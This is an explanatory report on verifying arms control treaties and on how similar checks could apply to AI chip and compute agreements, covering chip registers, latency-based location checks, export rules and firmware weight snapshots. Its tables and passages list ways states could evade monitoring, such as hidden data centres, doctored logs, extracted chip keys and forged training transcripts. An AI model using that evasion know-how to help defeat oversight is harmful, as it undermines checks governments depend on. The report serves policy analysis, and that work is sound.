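# Arms control verification and the verifiability of AI and compute agreements

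## How arms control treaties are verified

Arms control agreements limit which weapons states may build, keep or test. Verification is the process by which the parties gather evidence and judge from it whether the others are complying. Most of the world's experience with verification comes from nuclear treaties, and it has recently drawn interest from people considering international limits on artificial intelligence. Several proposals for such limits would control the specialised data-centre chips that companies use to train large models. Governments are unlikely to accept these limits unless they can check that their rivals keep them too.

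*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, divides verification into five parts. The treaty text defines what is allowed. Monitoring systems collect data, and analysts sort the data and compare sources. Political leaders then decide whether the result amounts to a violation and, if so, how to respond. A badly written text can undermine the later steps. The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each but never defined which warheads counted, so neither side could have checked the other's figure, even with excellent satellites. By contrast, START, the 1991 treaty on long-range missiles and bombers, had 124 agreed definitions, according to Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*.

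Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI often conflate two different activities that are both called nuclear verification. In the first, called safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with civilian nuclear programmes are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. In the second, rivals who have agreed to limit their weapons check each other. An IAEA inspector usually visits a country that has renounced nuclear weapons, whereas an American inspector at a Russian missile base works for the country those missiles threaten, and Russia is entitled to keep the missiles and protect secret information about them.

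### Counting missiles

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles, in 1972, the Soviets refused to admit inspectors because they feared spies. Each side instead relied on its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which the treaties call "national technical means". Both would have run these systems anyway, but the treaties added a promise not to interfere with the other side's sensors or hide forces from them. This rules out, for example, jamming a satellite or draping nets over mobile missiles (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Nobody ever defined "national technical means", and in 1985 SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, thought this was bound to cause friction. The promise was nevertheless repeated, in almost identical words, in START and its successor, New START.

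Inspectors can check inside buildings, which satellites cannot see into. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, was the first to send large numbers of inspectors onto the two countries' own territory. Each government first gave the other a list of its missiles, their dimensions and where it kept them. Baker points out that such a list is useful even if the government is lying. A visit to one base can disprove a false list of what each base holds, whereas an outsider would have to find most of the bases to disprove a false national total.

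In the first 90 days, American teams made 115 inspections under the INF Treaty, with 133 sites in the Soviet Union and allied countries open to them. A team flew to an agreed point of entry and only there named the site it wanted to see; the hosts then had nine hours to get it there. Inspectors counted and measured items at the site, and they also watched the host country destroy its missiles. By May 1991, 2,692 missiles had been destroyed, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American. When inspections ended in 2001, the American envoy Steven Steiner said the United States had conducted 540 and the other parties 311, for a total of 851 in thirteen years, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), a State Department release.

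The Americans posted a resident team to monitor a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, around the clock, and the Soviets did the same at Magna, Utah. Each team had about thirty monitors, who never entered the plant. A fence with sensors ensured that any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through one guarded gate, where the monitors could measure the load, weigh it and, if necessary, X-ray it. START continued the practice for mobile long-range missiles because it gave an exact count of new missiles entering the force, which satellites could not provide. The work was tedious, and one American inspector at Votkinsk recalled that months could pass without a missile to inspect.

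START was also harder to verify than the INF Treaty. Any missile an inspector finds under a total ban is a violation, but START set a numerical limit, so most missiles were legal and inspectors had to know whether each one they found was on the list. The negotiators therefore agreed to give each missile a unique identifier, in practice a serial number recorded in a shared database. A missile whose number did not belong at the base was evidence of cheating, which made it risky to bring hidden missiles to an ordinary base for maintenance or deployment.

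New START, in force from February 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its authors kept the main methods and trimmed the rest, partly to save money and partly because fifteen years of START had left far less doubt about what Russia owned. The main changes, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, were these:

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
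| Types of on-site inspection | 12 | 2 |
| Random short-notice inspections per side each year | 28 | 18 |
| Weapons with serial numbers in the database | Mobile long-range missiles | All long-range missiles and heavy bombers under the treaty |
| Missile factories | Resident monitors at the gate | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |
| Flight-test data | From nearly all tests | From at most five launches a year |
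| Warheads counted per missile | A fixed number for each missile type | The number actually on board |

The drop from 28 inspections to 18 is smaller than it looks, because a single New START visit could cover two tasks that START had kept separate. At a missile base, inspectors could check the inventory and also pick one missile and count its warheads. The hosts put a separate cover over each warhead so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

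Ten such visits a year cannot check every missile. They work because the host does not know which missile the inspectors will choose, but they are much better at catching large violations than small ones. If one missile in five carried extra warheads and inspectors picked ten missiles at random over a year, they would have an 89% chance of finding at least one with extras. If only one missile in a hundred carried extras, the chance would be about 10%.

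### After New START

The motto of these treaties was Ronald Reagan's "trust, but verify", a translation of the Russian *doveryai, no proveryai*. In practice, verification came first, and what trust there was grew out of it. The Congressional Research Service reports that many analysts valued START's inspections mainly for building this trust, because the inspections made two adversaries resolve questions about their most sensitive forces together, year after year.

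Verification also broke down before the limits did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and halted its data exchanges, though it said it would stay within the limits, and the United States responded in kind. The United States then had to judge Russian forces by national technical means alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that the State Department concluded Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it for part of the year. Satellites could rule out a large build-up, but determining whether there was a small excess would have required inspectors to count warheads on site.

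New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian strategic weapons without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. Its inspections, its database and its promise not to interfere with satellites ended too. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but a shared need, unlike a limit on weapons,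 cannot be verified by counting.

Both countries still have their satellites, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The IAEA still inspects civilian nuclear programmes around the world, and a global network of sensors still monitors for nuclear tests.

### Detecting nuclear tests from a distance

That network serves a treaty that has never entered into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has built its International Monitoring System anyway. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026).

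The facilities use four technologies. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Analysts can use these signals to locate an explosion, much as they locate an earthquake. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive traces, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. Analysts can estimate roughly where the traces came from by running a model of the world's winds backwards.

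Floyd says the system reliably detects explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. According to the news outlet Rudaw, Floyd said in New York in April 2026 that his organisation is "way less confident" below that size.

In February 2026, American officials alleged that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020, which China denied (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). The monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. According to Floyd (2026), they were so far below the 500-tonne level that nobody could establish their cause with confidence from those data alone. The size of any explosion is also uncertain. An expert estimate in WBHM's *U.S. releases new details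 on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* equates the signal to perhaps tens of tons of TNT, but a much bigger explosion in the middle of a large cavity could produce the same signal, and American officials say China used this method. The treaty allows on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, but only after it enters into force.

### How much doubt is acceptable

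Negotiators faced the same difficulty in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban would require some inspections of suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that neither figure came from a technical expert. Both were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, given that each extra inspection brought more assurance but also another opportunity for espionage. The two sides also disagreed about other things, including how inspections would work, so the gap between three and seven was not the only reason the full ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required on-site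 inspections.

American officials later tried to turn this judgement into a standard. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and cancel out the violator's advantage. The standard allows violations too small to matter militarily to go undetected. Random sampling suits it because sampling catches large violations far more often than small ones.

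The Reagan administration thought the 1970s standard, which required detecting only militarily significant violations, was too lax. Its officials believed the Soviet Union would break treaty terms even where it gained nothing militarily, and that ignoring such violations would be politically damaging. They asked for "effective" verification, which also had to detect lesser violations that might call for a political response. It is doubtful that the new word changed much. When Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988, he promised high but not perfect confidence of detecting a militarily significant deployment, which is close to the standard his colleagues had rejected. By 2011 the Congressional Research Service was using "effectively verifiable" to mean the 1970s standard.

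How much checking a government demands depends on what it thinks the other side wants. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, told the Senate in 2002 that the Moscow Treaty needed no detailed verification because neither side had an interest in evading it. Detecting a violation also does not guarantee a response. Many American critics of the Cold War treaties expected their government to catch the Soviets cheating and then do nothing, and Ifft thinks the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification regimes.

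### The track record

Baker's review is the most direct assessment of how well these verification systems have worked. It covers IAEA safeguards, the American-Russian weapons treaties and the test bans, and in each group the strongest widely used system had no known major failure. States made at most a few known attempts at serious cheating against these systems, and the systems detected all of them. Weaker, earlier systems did worse. For example, the IAEA's older safeguards focused on sites that countries had declared, and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

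There have been very few real trials, though. Baker finds only one country, Iran, known to have pursued a weapons programme under the IAEA's stronger rules. The three treaties with extensive inspections produced one allegation of serious secret cheating, over a Russian missile that the United States said broke the INF Treaty. The sensor network detected all six North Korean tests, but if those were independent trials, a network that missed 39% of all tests would still catch all six about one time in twenty. North Korea also announced its tests, whereas a state that wanted to cheat would keep the explosion small and muffle it. The disputed event of 2020, which became a public controversy only after Baker wrote, seems more relevant, and the network's data could not settle the dispute.

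It is also hard to know why so few states tried to cheat. Good verification may have deterred them, or they may have had no wish to cheat. In 2010, for example, most analysts expected Russia's ageing missile force to shrink with or without a treaty. Successful cheating would also be missing from the record. Baker replies that states want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, both of which depend on others knowing about the weapons, and that new governments often expose their predecessors' programmes. This argument is more reassuring about whole arsenals than about a small test or a few extra warheads, which a government might have good reason never to mention. Even for whole arsenals, Israel and South Africa are partial exceptions, since neither was quick to announce its weapons.

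Four countries built secret nuclear facilities while under safeguards designed to monitor declared ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb this way, governments gave the IAEA wider powers to look beyond declared sites.

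## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

For material that a country has declared, IAEA safeguards are a form of bookkeeping. The government reports how much uranium and plutonium each plant holds, and then every delivery and dispatch. About once a year the plant's operator takes stock, and inspectors compare the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

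If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and ends with 545 kg, then 5 kg is unaccounted for. The agency judges whether a gap matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

The accounting records are never exact, because nobody can measure tonnes of dissolved plutonium to the gram. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, a 1% measurement error amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also put numbered, tamper-evident seals on containers and point cameras at storage areas. If a seal is intact, they do not have to measure the contents again.

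### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Throughout the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found all the declared reactor fuel there. Iraqi scientists were also working on uranium enrichment at the centre, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya as well. Coalition aircraft bombed Tarmiya in the 1991 Gulf War, but American analysts did not understand what the plant was for until afterwards, when a defector described the programme and UN-backed inspectors tracked down the equipment.

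Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a country can choose to add to its safeguards. A country that does so must report much more, including its uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can swab surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. In 2003, swabs picked up particles of highly enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop, even though Iran had renovated it before letting inspectors take samples. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but Iran has signed and not ratified it.

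### A register of chips

Governments could keep similar accounts for AI chips. Few companies can make advanced chips, and the latest ones require lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, so a register could begin at the factory. The manufacturer would give each chip a unique identifier and report the buyer. Owners would then report where they installed the chip and when they sold or scrapped it. The material balance would work as it does for plutonium, except that chips can be counted exactly. An operator could not attribute a missing chip to measurement error and would have to explain where it went.

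Manufacturers might also under-report their output. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ten ways to check an AI agreement, proposes inspecting chip factories, because a plant's floor area and number of lithography machines limit how many chips it could have made. These inspections would matter most in China, where domestic firms make AI chips for domestic buyers and foreign companies' sales records don't cover them.

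Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors draw n serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. The chance that the draw misses any particular missing chip is 1 − n/100,000, so the chance that it misses all 1,000 is about (1 − n/100,000)^1000. To get that down to 10%, inspectors need

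n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1000)) ≈ 230

If 1,000 chips are missing, 230 checks give inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one gap. The same chance takes about 2,280 checks if 100 chips are missing, and 20,600 if 10 are. A larger register also requires more checks, so if 1,000 chips were missing from a register of 10 million, inspectors would have to check about 23,000. The host must also be unable to move chips from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors, which seals on the server racks are meant to prevent.

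Inspectors cannot find undeclared chips by sampling serial numbers from the register, however large the sample, because those chips are not in the register. They can partly make up for this by picking chips from the racks and looking them up in the register, much as START inspectors did with missiles. That would expose an unregistered chip in a declared data centre, but not one in a building the inspectors don't know about.

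A thousand AI chips are enough to be a concern, because in a year they could perform about as many operations as it took to train the most powerful models of 2024. Wasil and colleagues put that number at roughly 10²⁵. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that, so a thousand of them would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in a year. A "significant quantity" of chips would need regular revision, because each new generation of chips does more work and better algorithms get more out of the same work, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little.

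### Searching for undeclared sites

Wasil and colleagues pair each of their ten methods with ways a state might evade it. The first five need no permission from the suspected state, so they correspond to national technical means, though here the term covers much more than satellites and radar.

| Method | What it might reveal | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Build underground; pump heat into a large body of water |
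| Whistleblowers | Sites known to staff, contractors or neighbours | Strict secrecy; a small organisation |
| Energy monitoring | Unexplained electricity use | Mask the load; build inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Surges in imports of chips or parts | Make chips at home; use older chips |
| Financial intelligence | Large payments for AI hardware | Shell companies |
| Data-centre inspections | Undeclared chips or uses at a known site | Hide hardware; doctor logs |
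| Chip-factory inspections | Undeclared production | Hide manufacturing capacity |
| AI developer inspections | Unauthorised code or training | Hide code; move the work to an unregistered organisation |
| Chip location tracking | Chips away from their declared site | Alter the chip; fake its location |
| Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses, flagged by the hardware | Modify the chip's software; spread training out |

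The largest data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need around 140 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes. A site like that needs a substation and long rows of cooling units, which commercial satellites can photograph. Researchers outside government already use such pictures and building permits to estimate how much power the biggest sites use.

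From above, a data centre with a thousand AI chips might look like any other air-conditioned warehouse. Nvidia now sells systems that hold up to 72 AI chips and weigh nearly two tons, according to Fortune. Fourteen of them would hold a thousand chips, fit in one large room and draw roughly 2 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse power measurements may reveal only large violations. These figures don't imply a sharp size limit for detection, since a small site in an empty desert may stand out more than a large one in an industrial city.

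A satellite also cannot tell an AI data centre from one that hosts websites. A government could hide AI chips in a hall of a well-known, ordinary data centre, much as Iraq hid its enrichment work at Tuwaitha. Splitting 100,000 chips among a hundred small sites would make each site harder to see, but would slow down training because the sites would have to exchange data constantly. It would also require more deliveries and more staff, and any of the people involved might reveal the sites.

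Informants may therefore be the best way to find small sites. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying them, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties collected using their information. Three people who reported misconduct at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. An engineer who reported a secret government programme would take a much greater risk than a banker, though, and might need help leaving the country more than money.

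### Checking a chip's location

A chip that is switched on and connected to the internet can help show where it is. A trusted server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that takes t milliseconds must have come from within 150 × t km of the server.

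Suppose a company is allowed to use a chip only in Kuala Lumpur, and a server there receives the chip's signed reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 300 km away. If smugglers had taken it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. The smugglers could delay the reply but not speed it up, so they could not make the chip look closer to the server than it was.

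This works well for telling countries apart but is too imprecise to distinguish buildings reliably. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The check also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could use a small device in Kuala Lumpur to respond to the server while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A chip that does not respond might be stolen, broken or in a secure facility with no internet connection. Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip or for what purpose.

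Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that estimates location partly from this kind of delay. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (firms that buy AI chips and rent them out) outside the United States, but it has given no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, though the signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

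Such tools can look like a security threat to the country being monitored. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over "serious security issues", having heard that the company's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Each side learned from the serial numbers in START's database only what both had agreed to share. China would presumably want the same assurance about any location check in a treaty, including the right to examine how it worked.

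### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China, would make such checks compulsory. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad.

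Under that phrase, the department could choose location signals, company statements or data centre inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text describes the audits only as "periodic". An operator who knows the date of an audit can bring the chips back in time for it. To prevent similar evasion, inspectors under the INF Treaty named the site they wanted to see only after they had landed.

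In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers may have disagreed. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

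Other evidence favours Foster. Independent experts told Reuters that the technology was readily available, and Tom's Hardware reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. But Alphabet owns those chips and keeps them in its own buildings. It is fair to call tracking "untested" against a government that owned the chips and could take them apart.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December.

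### Rented compute

A chip can be where its owner declared it and still do work for someone in another country. Chinese companies have rented advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and no count of chips or check on their location would show this. The cloud provider has to find out who its customers are, as a bank must before opening an account, and who owns them, because a company registered in Singapore may belong to one in Beijing.

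Since November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the seller knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is based there. Sellers and data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

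"Significant" means more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). That is about 760 H100s on the measure American export rules normally use. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Nvidia reportedly now goes further by asking neoclouds for customer lists before allocating any chips. A customer could still try to rent smaller amounts from several providers under different names, so the providers or a regulator would have to compare the providers' records.

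The United States can regulate many of these providers directly. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the country and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value as a rough proxy for computing capacity. The US government could impose rules on those operators even for chips they installed years ago. It has much less power over the other operators, and a treaty would need other governments to impose similar duties on their own companies.

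### How chips differ from uranium

Uranium and plutonium emit radiation that detectors may pick up at a border, and handling them leaves particles behind. AI chips produce neither telltale radiation nor such residue. If a government cleared out a secret data centre the night before a visit, inspectors might find heavy power cables and cooling pipes, but an ordinary data centre has those too.

Hidden chips lose value faster than hidden plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years, because chips wear out and fall behind newer chips. Better algorithms partly offset this loss by letting old chips train more capable models than they could when new.

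The most awkward difference is that companies have already sold millions of AI chips without any register. Wasil and colleagues suggest adding tracking to these older chips or phasing them out. South Africa offers a nuclear precedent for reconstructing past stocks. It accepted full safeguards in 1991, having built and dismantled six bombs, and the IAEA went through years of production records to check its opening declaration. The IAEA found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but it had a cooperative government and only a few plants to deal with.

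Auditors could start from chip manufacturers' sales records, but those show the first buyer, who may no longer have the chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. If a treaty's opening inventory left out smuggled chips, every later audit could show no discrepancy even though those chips were still uncounted.

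## Checking what declared chips are used for

A complete register would show who has each AI chip and where it is, but not how it is being used. The same H100s can train a new model, run a finished one for customers (inference) or simulate the climate, and the data center looks much the same from outside in each case. Before inspectors can check how an owner uses its chips, they need a rule defining which uses the agreement covers.

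Most existing rules count the operations that go into training a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety and transparency at AI companies, starts at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists. A common approximation is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. For a model with 280 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens, that gives

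6 × 280 billion × 5.9 trillion ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations

which is just under the EU's line. Compute also roughly predicts how capable a model will be, and a run of this size needs hundreds or thousands of AI chips, so inspectors have something physical to look for.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Better algorithms get more capability out of each operation. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A law with a fixed threshold would then miss models it was meant to cover.

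Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own could miss capable models and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

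*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute, because small, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest may still exceed 10²⁶.

Governments could instead limit a measure closer to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models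 to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore miss whatever that stage adds. Inspectors would also need a way to test the model itself, which is harder than counting chips.

### Shavit's design

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is the founding proposal for checking compliance with a compute threshold. It relies on a record that each chip keeps of its own work.

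Training gradually changes a model's parameters, or weights. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip always holds the latest values of its share of the weights. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software, called firmware, briefly freezes the chip at random moments and copies its share to the owner's storage. The firmware also computes a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the copy. Inspectors get only the hash, so the weights stay secret, but the owner cannot later pass off different weights as the ones on the chip. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew it could load harmless weights just beforehand.

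The owner must also keep a "training transcript" for each model, containing the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights saved during training. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the owner must produce a transcript that leads to the weights that match it. A genuine transcript shows how much compute the run used and what data went into it.

Repeating the whole run to test the transcript would cost as much as the original. Shavit borrows a cheaper test, "proof of learning", from a 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues. Inspectors pick two saved sets of weights, W₁ and W₂, a known number of training steps apart. They start from W₁, repeat those steps with the recorded data and obtain W₂′. The segment passes if

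‖W₂ − W₂′‖ < ε

meaning that the distance between the recorded and repeated weights is below a small tolerance, ε. Some tolerance is necessary because tiny hardware differences make two runs drift apart. Inspectors do this for only a few segments, which they choose by a rule of thumb.

This test is the weakest part of the design, since other researchers have built false transcripts that passed the original version. A cheating government would also know the true transcript and might spend more on a forgery than on the training run. Shavit suggests making owners log a hash of their settings and data before training begins, when they cannot know which weights the chip will later record. That is hard for reinforcement learning, where a model often generates its training data during training.

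Inspectors then visit a random sample of chips, or have them sent to a neutral site. They compare serial numbers with the register, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. Shavit assumes that a government with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its firmware, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could see.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips that inspectors must check in each monitoring period:

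s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be found |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Compute threshold | 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations |
| a | Operations one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹, for an H100 |
| T | Length of the training run | 365 days |
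| C | Chips the owner has | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |

An owner needs at least H / (a × T) chips to perform H operations in a year. Here that is 314, or 0.314% of the 100,000. A chip that takes a snapshot every ten days on average has a 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, chance of taking at least one in 30 days. One random inspection therefore has about a 0.298% chance of finding an incriminating snapshot. To bring the chance of missing every one down to 10%, inspectors need

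log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771 inspections

over the year, or about 64 in each 30-day period. Stretching the run over more time would let the owner use fewer chips, but each would face more rounds of inspection, so this barely helps.

The formula assumes that chips work at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the run would need 785 chips and inspectors would need only about 310 checks. Snapshots from the first H operations do not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there legally. The 90% figure therefore applies to a run that reaches twice the threshold. To have the same chance of catching a run that reaches H itself, inspectors must use H/2 in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of checks.

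Each tenfold cut in the threshold raises the number of inspections about tenfold. For the same 100,000 chips, a threshold of 10²⁶ requires about 75 inspections a year, 10²⁵ about 760 and 10²⁴ about 7,600. If governments keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, they will need many more inspectors.

A government could also spread a run across several companies, so Shavit treats all the world's chips as one pool. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations takes 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed depends on the world's total computing power rather than its number of chips, and is about eight for every million H100s or their equivalent in newer chips.

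Staffing is manageable at 10²⁵. Chips outside the system are a bigger problem because they set a minimum size for the runs inspectors can detect, much as the test-ban network has a 500-tonne detection limit. Firmware also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, so Shavit would exempt some chips until researchers find a way to tell the two apart.

### What later methods can prove

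*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions about a known data centre: whether the declared work is what the operator says it is, and whether the chips also did undeclared work. It describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could use these three soon, but whistleblowing and interviews work less well if only a few loyal people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues think states will probably be able to get round the technical layers until much more research has been done.

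The main technical options, along with company records, compare as follows:

| Method | What it can show | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept by the chip | Which weights or software were on the chip | Secure hardware; some old chips may need replacing | Some features exist, but a state might defeat them |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Trusted devices inside the data centre | Suitable devices and analysis still needed |
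| Re-execution | Whether declared work gives the declared result | Repeating a sample on trusted chips | Tested in research, with known forgeries |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a particular model gave a particular answer | About 72 times the original computation | Open-source prototype |
| Power sensing | Whether a chip is doing undeclared training | Sensors and trusted reference recordings | Early experiment |
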